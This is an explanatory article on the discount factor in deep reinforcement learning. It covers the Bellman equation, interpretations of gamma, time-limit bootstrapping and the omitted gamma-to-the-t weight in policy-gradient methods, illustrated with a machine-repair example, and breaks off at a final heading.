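# Discount factors in deep reinforcement learning, and the assumptions that rewards add up over time and that value depends only on the current state

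## Rewards, returns and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, estimates how much reward will follow them, or does both. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) lists successes of this approach, including playing Atari games at a superhuman level from the pixels on the screen and beating top professionals at poker.

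Almost all of this work scores behaviour by its return, a weighted sum of the rewards from some step onward. For every step of delay, a reward's weight shrinks by a constant factor between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma). This model assumes that the worth of a whole course of events is a sum over its steps (additivity), that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for what follows (the Markov property), and that a single constant discount rate applies throughout. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that researchers adopted the model for practical reasons and that nobody had shown it to be suitable for general use, for instance as a model of human preferences. Its track record came from tasks with clear objectives, such as games.

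### A machine that wears out

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. Puterman and Chan (2021) give it five components: decision times, states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. They don't include the discount factor, γ, but Pitis does, so authors differ on whether it is part of the task or of how the task is scored.

Suppose a workshop owns one machine, which each morning is either good or worn. When it is good, the owner can only run it, which earns 6, and the next morning it is equally likely to be good or worn. When it is worn, the owner can either run it or repair it. Running it earns 6 but destroys it, and the process ends. Repairing it costs 1 (a reward of −1), and the next morning it is good again.

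A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The two possible policies here are to run the machine until it fails or to repair it whenever it is worn. Running it to failure produces episodes, which are stretches of activity with a natural end, while repairing it keeps the workshop going forever.

Suppose γ = 0.8 and, in one episode, the machine is good on Monday and Tuesday and worn on Wednesday, when the owner runs it to destruction. The reward is 6 each day, so the return from Monday is 6 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.64 × 6 = 14.64, and the return from Tuesday is 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8. If the machine had worn out a day earlier, Monday's return would have been 10.8. The value function averages over these chance outcomes, giving the expected return from each state under a given policy. The good and worn states have values of 14 and 6 under the policy of running the machine to failure, and 20 and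 15 under the policy of repairing it.

### Deriving the Bellman equation

Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to get those numbers, because the value function obeys a recursion. Fix a policy, call the current state s and the next one s′, and write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards from today onward. E( … | s ) stands for the average over everything that may happen, given that today's state is s. By definition,

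V(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … | s )

Additivity comes in first. Since the total is a sum, today's reward comes off the front, and nothing that happens later can change what it contributed:

V(s) = E( r₀ | s ) + E( γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … | s )

An owner who judged each month by its worst day could not value today's takings separately from those of later days, because the importance of today's takings would depend on the days still to come. Lecturers at the University of Washington call additivity "time separability" and introduce it to students as the model's "first simplifying assumption".

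The constant γ does the next piece of work. Every term in the remainder carries at least one factor of γ, so one factor comes out:

V(s) = E( r₀ | s ) + γ E( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s )

The sum on the right now has the same form as the original but starts one day later. This works only because each weight is the same fraction of the one before. If the weights were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, factoring 1/2 out of the terms after the first would leave weights of 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, so tomorrow's total would weight rewards differently from today's.

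The remaining average runs over possible next states, each with its probability P(s′ | s):

V(s) = E( r₀ | s ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) E( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, s′ )

Here the Markov property is needed. Once s′ is known, the fact that the process came from s adds no information about what follows, so s drops out of the last expression. What is left is the expected return from s′, which is V(s′):

V(s) = E( r₀ | s ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

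This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) developed the theory for making decisions in many stages about a system whose condition at any time depends on a set of state variables.

The values under each policy can be found by solving two equations, one for each state, instead of computing an infinite sum. For the policy of running to failure, V(worn) = 6, since no rewards follow. Then V(good) = 6 + 0.8 × (½ V(good) + ½ × 6), which gives V(good) = 14. For the repair policy, V(worn) = −1 + 0.8 V(good) and V(good) = 6 + 0.4 V(good) + 0.4 V(worn), which give V(worn) = 15 and V(good) = 20.

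The Markov step requires the transitions, the rewards and the policy to depend only on the current state, and the rules to stay the same from day to day. If a worn machine failed sooner after three repairs than after one, the state "worn" would not be enough to predict its future. The usual remedy is state augmentation, in which the modeller adds the number of past repairs to the state. Pitis also sets out a separate condition called Markov preference, under which the ranking of possible futures from a state must not depend on the time or on the path that led there. An owner who minds a second repair more when it comes in the same week as the first has preferences that depend on history, even if the machine itself satisfies the Markov property.

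### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still count. If no reward exceeds M, no return can exceed M/(1−γ). In the workshop, γ = 0.8 and M = 6, so the upper bound is 30. The half-life, the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, is ln(0.5)/ln(γ).

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
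|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.90 |

At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, since about 37 per cent of the total weight at γ = 0.99 lies beyond step 100. A steady stream of late rewards therefore matters a good deal, even though a single late reward hardly does. The effective horizon is measured in steps, not seconds. An agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of ten seconds, and a designer who doubles the rate of action must raise γ to about 0.995 to keep the horizon at ten seconds.

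Changing γ can change which behaviour is best. At γ = 0.8, the workshop's repair policy is worth more from the good state than running to failure. At γ = 0.5, repairing is worth 9.2 and running to failure is worth 10, because an owner who discounts steeply prefers to take the reward of 6 today and lose the machine. The two policies are worth the same at a γ of about 0.62.

### Three readings of the same number

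γ has three current interpretations, which come from different fields.

Economists read the discount factor as a preference for having things sooner. The usual starting point is Paul Samuelson's 1937 paper "A Note on Measurement of Utility", although Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's aim was instead to measure utility on a scale where the size of a difference is meaningful. To do so, Samuelson imagined a person spreading income over time. In his model, an income stream x is worth the integral of U(x)e^(−πt) over time t, where U(x) is the satisfaction from income at that moment and π is the rate of discount. The weight is multiplied by e^(−π) over each unit of time, so e^(−π) is the discount factor γ.

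Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", but Fievet remarks that the reader may never find the later refinement this wording implies. A constant rate makes preferences consistent over time, meaning that a plan preferred now is still preferred when its later steps arrive. In Fievet's example, someone indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 in a year is also indifferent between 1,000 in five years and 1,100 in six. Additivity rules out some preferences, such as those of a diner whose enjoyment of a first course depends on whether a second will follow.

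In finance, the discount factor comes from an interest rate and need not reflect anyone's preferences. In QuantEcon's textbook example, a manager values a firm's future profits using a discount factor of 1/(1+r), which is about 0.95 when the interest rate r is 5 per cent.

Interpreting the discount factor γ as a chance of survival goes back to game theory. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players who move from state to state while one pays the other. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, his games had a non-zero chance of ending at every step, whatever the players did. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows that if the chance of stopping is at least s and no payoff exceeds M, the expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + …, which is M/s. This is the same ceiling as M/(1−γ), with the chance of survival 1−s in place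 of γ. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, treats discounted games as special cases of games that may stop.

Suppose the landlord closes the workshop with probability 0.2 at the end of each day, and the owner does not discount. The expected undiscounted total under the repair policy is still 20, and the business lasts five days on average, which is the effective horizon. On this reading, γ is a measurable fact about the world. If the owner does not know the closing rate, a single constant γ generally no longer describes the discounting.

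The third account treats γ as a device that keeps infinite sums finite. Without discounting or the landlord, the repair policy earns an infinite total, but so would a policy that earned half as much every day, so their totals can't be used to compare them. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) allows γ = 1 when the number of steps is fixed in advance, because the sum is then finite. A γ below 1 also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve by repetition. If both states start with a guessed value of 0 under the repair policy, repeatedly applying the equation changes the good state's value to 6, then 8, then 10.72, eventually approaching 20. The largest possible error shrinks by at least a fifth each round. Kalogiannis gives the corresponding argument for Shapley's games, with 1−s as the shrinking factor.

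Operations researchers developed this side of the subject. Howard (1960) is a book of methods for Markov processes with rewards. Howard is associated with policy iteration, which computes the values of a policy, switches to any action that looks better by those values, and repeats. If the machine's owner starts with a policy of running it until it fails, the good state is worth 14. Repairing a worn machine is then worth −1 + 0.8 × 14 = 10.2, compared with 6 for running it, so the owner switches to repairing it. After that, no further switch helps. Howard (2002) recalled that he was already writing his thesis in 1957 and did not know of Bellman's ideas on the method.

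Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, credited Howard with solving the discounted problem, called the undiscounted one substantially harder, and approached it by letting the discount factor rise towards 1. The resulting theorem, as given in Brown University's *Blackwell Optimality*, is that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor above a threshold. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. In the workshop example, the repair policy is Blackwell optimal and the threshold is the 0.62 found above, so an owner who treats discounting only as a mathematical device will act the same with 0.7 as with 0.99. Sladký notes in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* that Blackwell's proof was nonconstructive. In a large problem, the threshold may be unknown. The alternative is to drop γ and maximise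 average reward per step.

The arithmetic is the same under all three interpretations, but a wrong γ means something different in each. If γ is a preference, a wrong value gives the agent the wrong goal. If it is a survival rate, a wrong value misstates the chance of surviving each step. If it is a computational device, any value below 1 distorts the objective somewhat, and the designer has to decide how much distortion to accept in return for easier computation.

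### The task and the trained agent

Everything so far concerns how an observer scores behaviour, and an observer can compute a value function for any policy, even one that contains no numbers. For example, a worker can follow the rule "repair when worn, otherwise run" without estimating value or using a discount factor. This rule is the best policy available at γ = 0.8, but it is also the best for every γ from about 0.62 up to 1, so nobody could recover γ by watching the worker.

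Claims about the task and claims about the trained agent need separate evidence. The claims that rewards add up, that value depends only on the current state, and that one discount rate captures what the designer wants are about the task. The claims that training has produced a function inside the network that estimates return, and that the network consults it to choose among plans (a plan-grading function), are about the agent. A discounted sum might fit the designer's preferences perfectly even if the trained network doesn't choose plans by estimating return. A network might also contain good estimates of a return that describes the task poorly.

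Samuelson was similarly careful about people, calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that an individual behaves so as to maximise an integral of this form. On Fievet's reading, the integral is a representation in the economist's mind, and Samuelson left open whether it also reliably describes the person's thinking.

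## Where the discount factor enters the training algorithms

The workshop's owner can solve the Bellman equation by hand because there are only two states. An agent that plays a video game or steers a robot faces far too many states for that, so a neural network estimates the values and a training algorithm corrects the network from experience. The algorithm uses the discount factor γ whenever it calculates what an estimate should have been. In one large family of algorithms, γ should in theory also appear in another step, but most programs leave it out there.

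### The target in deep Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. For the worn machine at γ = 0.8, Q is 6 for running it and 15 for repairing it. An agent with these two numbers can pick the better action without knowing how machines wear out. In deep Q-learning, a network takes the state as input and outputs a Q value for each action.

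After every step the algorithm has a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From this record it computes a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. It then adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves towards y. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with two substitutions. One observed next state stands in for the average over all possible next states, and the network's present estimate stands in for the true value. Using an estimate in this way is bootstrapping.

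Suppose that early in training the network estimates the good machine's value at 10 instead of 20. Repairing the worn machine gives a reward of −1 and leads to a good machine, so the target for repairing is −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7. As the estimate for the good machine rises to 20, the target rises to 15.

Bootstrapping passes errors as well as information back to earlier states, and γ limits how far the errors travel. If the estimate for the next state is too high by 10, the target for the current state is too high by 10γ, and the target for the state before that is too high by 10γ². An error keeps about 37 per cent of its size after 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and doesn't shrink at γ = 1.

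### Looking several steps ahead

An algorithm can collect several real rewards before it falls back on an estimate. The n-step target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

If the machine is good on Monday and Tuesday and all the estimates are still 0, the one-step target for Monday is 6 and the two-step target is 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8, which is closer to the true value of 20. An n-step target gives the estimate a weight of γⁿ, so longer targets rely less on the estimate but depend more on chance events during those n steps.

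Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, uses such targets with two networks. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates V(s). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and checks whether each action turned out better or worse than the critic's estimate. It then raises or lowers the action's probability, within limits that keep the new policy close to the old one. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) used batches of 2,048 steps. To compute the critic's targets, their program starts from the critic's estimate at the end of the batch and works backwards, multiplying the running total by γ and adding the reward at each step.

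The actor needs the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The simplest estimate of it is the one-step error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic has the correct values for the repair policy, 20 for a good machine and 15 for a worn one. If a good machine is still good the next morning, δ = 6 + 16 − 20 = 2. If it has worn out, δ = 6 + 12 − 20 = −2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so δ averages to zero, as it should, since the owner had only one action to choose from.

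Generalised advantage estimation, which usually accompanies PPO, adds up later errors too:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The extra number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first error counts, and at λ = 1 the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the whole discounted return minus V(s). Only the product γλ appears in the weights, but changing γ changes the objective, whereas λ only sets how much the algorithm relies on the critic. If the critic were exact, every λ would give the right advantage on average.

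Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set λ to 0.95 in the neural network experiments in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. With γ = 0.99, the product γλ is about 0.94, and the weights sum to the equivalent of about 17 steps. The rest of the 100-step horizon has to come from the critic's value estimates. Because γ and λ both affect the weights, Zhang and colleagues switched off generalised advantage estimation to study γ alone.

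### True endings and time limits

When an episode truly ends, no rewards follow, so the target is just r. Programs implement this by multiplying γ by (1 − done), where done is 1 on the last step and 0 before it. Ending an episode is therefore the same as setting γ to zero for one step. When the owner runs the worn machine to destruction, the target is 6, regardless of the network's estimates for other states.

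*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this technique to safety rules. Its discount for each step is γ(1 − done)α, where α is 1 while the agent follows the rules and falls exponentially with the size of any violation. A violation makes all later rewards count for less, as a chance of dying would, but the simulation continues. This matches Shapley's reading of γ as a chance of survival, where that chance depends on what the agent does.

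A time limit often cuts off an episode that could have continued, though it looks like an ending in the data. Training programs commonly reset a simulated robot after 1,000 steps so that it meets a variety of situations, even if it was walking well and could have kept going. If the program sets γ to zero at the reset, it trains the critic on the false premise that rewards stop there.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step, its state looks the same at every step, and γ = 0.99, so the correct value is 100. If the program mistakenly treats a time limit of T steps as a true ending, and the critic's input doesn't include the time step, each step appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode. The effective discount factor is then γ(1 − 1/T), and the learned value falls to about 91 for T = 1,000, 75 for T = 300 and 34 for T = 50.

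*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this apparent chance of death also depends on the agent's behaviour. The episode ends in the starting state once every T steps if the agent stays there throughout, but never if the agent always leaves. Experience stored from an earlier policy therefore becomes misleading. Earlier researchers had found that large stores of old experience hurt learning on a grid task. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this harm, then removed most of it by bootstrapping at the time limit.

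Their remedy depends on the task. If the real task is to do well within a fixed period, the time limit truly ends the task, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. They illustrate this with two states. In the first, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, which gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this plan, and its best option is never to jump. Adding the remaining time to the state, a form of state augmentation, restores the Markov property.

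If the task itself has no time limit, the program should reset the simulation when training cuts an episode off, but still use r + γV(s′) as the target for the last step. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. In PPO with generalised advantage estimation, the only change needed is to keep the critic's estimate of the last state whenever an episode stops for a reason outside the task.

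"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares the treatments on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one, a penalty of 1 per move, and a limit of three steps. The standard Q-learning agent did not observe the remaining time, and its target was r alone at timeouts and bootstrapped everywhere else. Its values spread to cells from which no goal could be reached in time. By the paper's formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal gets a value of about 12 from that goal alone, although an agent there with three steps left can do no better than stay still and receive 0. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it. An agent that observed the remaining time stayed put when it could not reach a goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go for the most rewarding goal, which is right when the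 limit is used only for training.

The difference also shows up in simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping to train an agent on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead told the agent the remaining time in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which increases the distance covered in 300 steps but is a bad way to walk.

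*Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed that bootstrapping at time limits helps, most of all on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit more often. It also noted that researchers often overlooked this choice or did not document it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience.

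### One discount factor per step length

A designer who shortens the steps must raise γ to keep the same horizon in seconds. If each step is half as long, two new steps cover the time of one old step, so each should use a discount factor of √γ. A reward that accrues with time should also be halved at each step, or the total will roughly double. λ should become √λ so that the sum of errors in generalised advantage estimation covers the same stretch of time. In general, the new discount factor is the old one raised to the power of the new step length divided by the old.

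Control tasks often have very short steps. Pardo and colleagues equate a million steps of Hopper with two hours, so each step lasts about 7 milliseconds. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is less than a second.

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) found that standard deep Q-learning performed worse at small time steps, even when γ was rescaled to keep the objective the same. As the step shrinks, each action affects the return less. If the wrong action loses 1 unit of reward per second, choosing it for a tenth of a second loses about 0.1, and choosing it for a thousandth loses about 0.001, while the value of the state stays the same. Q(s, a) therefore approaches V(s) for every action, and the two are equal in the limit of continuous time. At small steps, the network has to rank actions by differences smaller than its own errors. The paper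 proposes a modified algorithm that still works at these step sizes.

Published settings therefore mean little without the length of the task beside them:

| Experiment | γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Time limit in training (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on standard simulated robots, Pardo and colleagues | 0.99 and 1 | 100; unlimited | 1,000 (50 for a reaching arm) |
| PPO pushing a cube to a series of targets, Pardo and colleagues | 0.99 | 100 | 50 |
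| Q-learning on the two-goal grid, Pardo and colleagues | 0.99 | 100 | 3 |
| PPO on six simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 | 20 to 200; unlimited | 1,000 |
| Exact policy updates on a car-rental problem and a grid, Wang and colleagues | 0.7 | 3.3 | none |

The same discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which is a tenth of a robot's episode but twice the length of an episode in the cube task. At the start of a cube episode, about 60 per cent of the total discount weight lies beyond the 50-step limit. A program that treats the limit as an ending ignores that weight, which helps explain why partial-episode bootstrapping improved results so much there. On the six robots, Zhang and colleagues got their best results with a critic discount below 1 even though they scored the agents on undiscounted reward, which is a finding about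 how critics learn.

### The weight that most programs drop

PPO descends from policy gradient methods, which change the actor's parameters θ in the direction that increases some objective fastest. Let J(θ) be the expected discounted return from the start of an episode. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction as

∇J(θ) = E( Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) )

where the sum runs over the steps t of the episode, and ψ(s, a) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). γ appears here twice. Inside Q, it discounts the rewards that come after step t. Outside, the weight γᵗ reflects that step t is itself some way from the start, so an improvement there adds less to the return of the whole episode. At γ = 0.99 the outer weight is 0.37 at step 100 and about 0.007 at step 500.

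Most programs keep the inner discount but drop the outer weight, γᵗ. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, and found that none applied γᵗ to the actor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned this omission. Two others, which introduced A3C and ACKTR, wrongly presented the expression without γᵗ as the gradient of the discounted return.

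Leaving out the outer weight γᵗ has practical advantages. In a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, an actor trained with this weight learns almost nothing from the second half, although the designer has simulated those steps and presumably wants the robot to walk well in them too. Designers also usually judge the result by undiscounted reward. Without the weight, the actor learns at every step to do well over roughly the next hundred steps. When γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, the weight is always 1, so leaving it out changes nothing.

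### An update without an objective

Nota and Thomas asked whether the update direction that remains after dropping γᵗ is the gradient of any function. In their first example, the agent starts in state 1, where it either continues to state 2 or stops. In state 2, it either collects a reward of 1 or gets nothing, and the episode ends. Let p be the probability of continuing and q the probability of collecting the reward, each with its own parameter.

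The discounted return is γpq, so its derivative is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. The update without γᵗ still uses γq for p, but it uses p instead of γp for q, because the decision in state 2 comes one step into the episode and the update omits the factor of γ for that step.

No objective has this update as its gradient, because the gains and losses along a gradient cancel around any closed path, and these credits do not cancel when γ < 1. For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and p = q = 0.1. Raising p to 0.9 gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, and then raising q to 0.9 gains 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Lowering p back to 0.1 loses 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, and lowering q back to 0.1 loses 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The total is a gain of 0.32 instead of zero. This total equals (1 − γ) times the area the path encloses, so it is zero only when γ = 1.

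Nota and Thomas prove the same point with calculus. If F₁ and F₂ are the two components of a gradient, the derivative of F₁ with respect to the second parameter must equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to the first. Here the derivative of F₁ is γ times the derivative of F₂.

In this example, both credits are positive whenever γ is above 0, so p and q still rise towards 1, which is the best policy. An update can steadily improve an objective without being its gradient, and not being the gradient of any objective does no harm by itself.

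The second example shows a harmful case. The agent makes two decisions in a row, and one parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in both. On the first decision, A earns 1 and B loses 1. On the second, A loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A yields 99 in total, and always choosing B yields −99. With γ = 0, only immediate reward counts, so the discounted return from the start is just the first reward, and A is still the better choice.

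The update without γᵗ adds the contributions of both decisions at full weight. The first raises p by 2p(1−p), since A is better by 2 there. The second lowers p by 4p(1−p), since A looks worse by 4 when the later 100 doesn't count. The net change is −2p(1−p), which is negative whenever 0 < p < 1, so the agent moves towards always choosing B, the worst policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted return. p would rise if the update included γᵗ, which would give the second decision a weight of zero, or if there were no discounting at all, since the 100 would then count. The update fails because it ignores the later 100 when evaluating the second decision but still gives that decision full weight.

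Nota and Thomas chose a discount factor of 0, an extreme value, for simplicity. They note that similar examples exist at 0.99 and above if the episode is long enough, but they don't show that common tasks resemble these examples.

Nota and Thomas also narrowed their conclusion. They first wrote that most policy gradient methods do not follow the gradient of any function. In a revision dated October 2026, they say that the update need not be a gradient, and that the theorem covers the plain update, with exact action values, summed over episodes from the current policy. The theorem does not settle the case of PPO, which maximises a temporary objective built from each fixed batch, because that objective does have a gradient. It also does not settle the case of soft actor-critic, another of the eight algorithms, which draws states from stored experience and adds a reward for randomness.

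### When the dropped weight does no harm

Wang and colleagues prove that the update without γᵗ can reach the best policy despite its bias. Their result concerns tabular policies, in which every state has parameters of its own. In the softmax version, the update for action a in state s is

d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a)

where d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in s, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and A(s, a) is its advantage. Restoring γᵗ would replace d(s) with a share that favours early steps. The share is the same for every action in a state, so it changes how fast the state's policy moves but not in which direction. An action with a positive advantage gains ground either way. As long as no state's share shrinks to zero, every state gets corrected in the end.

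Several assumptions keep the shares above zero. Every state must be a possible starting state. Episodes must end with probability 1 under every policy or, in a task that never ends, every policy must keep visiting all states without falling into a fixed cycle. The proof also assumes exact expected updates, with no sampling noise. Under these conditions, the discounted return converges to its maximum for any constant step size.

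Dropping γᵗ biases the update but can speed up learning. If each state has a single best action, the error of the biased update divided by the error of the correct one approaches the average, over states, of the discounted share divided by the ordinary share. For two states with discounted shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and ordinary shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the average of 0.9/0.7 and 0.1/0.3 is about 0.81, so the biased update ends up with about a fifth less error. If the discounted and ordinary shares are swapped, the average is about 1.89, so the biased update ends up with nearly twice the error. In both cases, the update that gives the second state less weight is slower.

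This proof is compatible with the counterexamples of Nota and Thomas. In their first example, each state has its own parameter, so the update still finds the best policy even though it is not the gradient of any objective. In the second, two decisions share a parameter. With separate parameters, the agent would learn A for the first decision and B for the second, which is short-sighted but optimal for γ = 0. With a shared parameter, the second decision's contribution to the update can outweigh the first's, so the weights of the two decisions determine the update's direction as well as its speed.

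Neural networks share parameters across all states, so the tabular proof does not cover them. For general policies, Wang and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. The gap between the biased and the correct direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ and, if the objective is smooth enough, the biased updates keep returning to points where the correct gradient is small. However, the gradient can also be small at a poor policy. The guarantee is also loose for long episodes, because their bound on the difference between the two sets of shares is at least 2(1 − γ) times the longest average episode length under any policy. With episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the bound is at least 20, but the difference can never exceed 2. For episodes of this length, the bound is informative only when γ is above 0.999.

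### Tests with neural networks

For networks, the evidence has to come from experiments, and Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct ones. In their second scenario, the designer wants to maximise discounted return, so in theory γᵗ clearly belongs in the update. They trained PPO with and without the γᵗ weight on Ant and HalfCheetah, a four-legged and a two-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, at several discount factors, which made twelve tasks. They tuned the learning rates for each setting and averaged 30 runs. Standard PPO, which omits the weight, achieved a higher discounted return in eight of the twelve tasks.

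Their explanation starts from the identity 1 = γᵗ + (1 − γᵗ). Standard PPO gives every step a weight of 1, so it does the theoretically correct update, with weight γᵗ, plus an extra one with weight 1 − γᵗ, which grows over the episode. They suspected that the extra update helps by training the lower layers of the network, which turn raw observations into useful features. At γ = 0.95 the weights γᵗ over a whole episode add up to only 20, so a correctly weighted actor gets about as much training signal from 1,000 steps as from 20 steps at full weight.

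To test this, they built a network with two outputs that shared their lower layers. The first controlled the robot and learned with weight γᵗ. The second learned with weight 1 − γᵗ but never chose an action, so its extra weight on late steps could influence behaviour only through the shared layers. This made the missing part of the update an auxiliary task. The hybrid improved on correctly weighted PPO in all eight tasks where standard PPO had won, and roughly matched standard PPO by the end of training in five of them. They call the improvement unclear for Ant at discount factors of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.9, and suggest that the controlling output learned too slowly there. The result supports their explanation for most of the tasks, but not for all of standard PPO's advantage.

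They then changed the environment so that late steps would mislead the actor. The reward changed sign after the first step at which γᵗ falls below 0.05, which is step 59 at γ = 0.95, so a robot that had earned reward for running forward now lost reward for it. The later steps carry less than 5 per cent of the weight in the discounted return, so the best policy by that measure depends almost entirely on the early steps, but standard PPO trains on the late steps at full weight. In ten of the twelve tasks, both the correctly weighted version and the hybrid beat standard PPO by a large margin.

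The actor's input included the time step, so a perfect learner could have run forward early and reversed later. The failure of standard PPO therefore looks like the shared-parameter problem of Nota and Thomas's second example, this time in a real network, where updates from late in the episode also change behaviour at the start. In the unmodified environments this effect is useful, because a robot does much the same thing at step 500 as at step 5.

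These experiments cover two robots and one algorithm, with generalised advantage estimation switched off. Zhang and colleagues left out four other robots, three because their episodes usually ended before the reward would have flipped and one because its rewards were too large. Wang and colleagues later compared the two weightings with generalised advantage estimation switched on, in two small grid worlds and on Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its tip up to a target height. The version without γᵗ often learned faster at the lower discount factors, although in one grid world the version with γᵗ sometimes improved faster at first. As γ approached 1, the two versions generally behaved more alike.

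## Why a shorter horizon than the task's often trains better

When episodes have a maximum length, training with a discount factor below 1 often works better than training with γ = 1, even though designers usually judge agents by undiscounted reward, which is what γ = 1 optimizes. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents on Hopper, the one-legged jumping robot, with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and scored all of them on total reward. The best discount factor was about 0.99. Agents trained with lower values didn't plan far enough ahead, and training became unstable at higher values.

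Agents trained with γ below 0.99 scored worse because they pursued a different goal from the one the score measures. This doesn't explain the drop above 0.99, where the training objective moves closer to the score, so something about learning must get harder as γ approaches 1.

### Slower convergence, larger errors and more noise

When an algorithm solves the Bellman equation by repeated updates, each update leaves up to a fraction γ of the error in the values, so a higher γ means more updates. A neural network also introduces new errors, because it can't represent the values exactly. If each update adds an error of up to 1 and keeps a fraction γ of the old error, the total error can reach 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

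Randomness in the rewards adds further noise. If the reward at each step varies independently with a variance of 1, the discounted return has a variance of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which also rises steeply with γ.

| γ | Rounds to cut an error to 1% | Largest build-up if each update adds an error of 1 | Variance of a 1,000-step return if each reward has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 10 | 5 |
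| 0.99 | 459 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 1,000 | 433 |
| 1 | no guarantee | unlimited | 1,000 |

Larger errors and more noise matter because the differences that the agent needs to detect often don't grow with γ, even though the returns do. In the workshop, under the repair policy, a good machine is worth 20 and a worn one 15 at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.99 they are worth about 368 and 364, so the gap is still about 5. A network whose estimates are off by 2 per cent can tell the two states apart at 0.8 but not at 0.99. Noise also hides differences between actions when an action affects mainly the next few rewards, because the later rewards then add variance to the return and little information about the action.

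### Tetris and the two opposing terms

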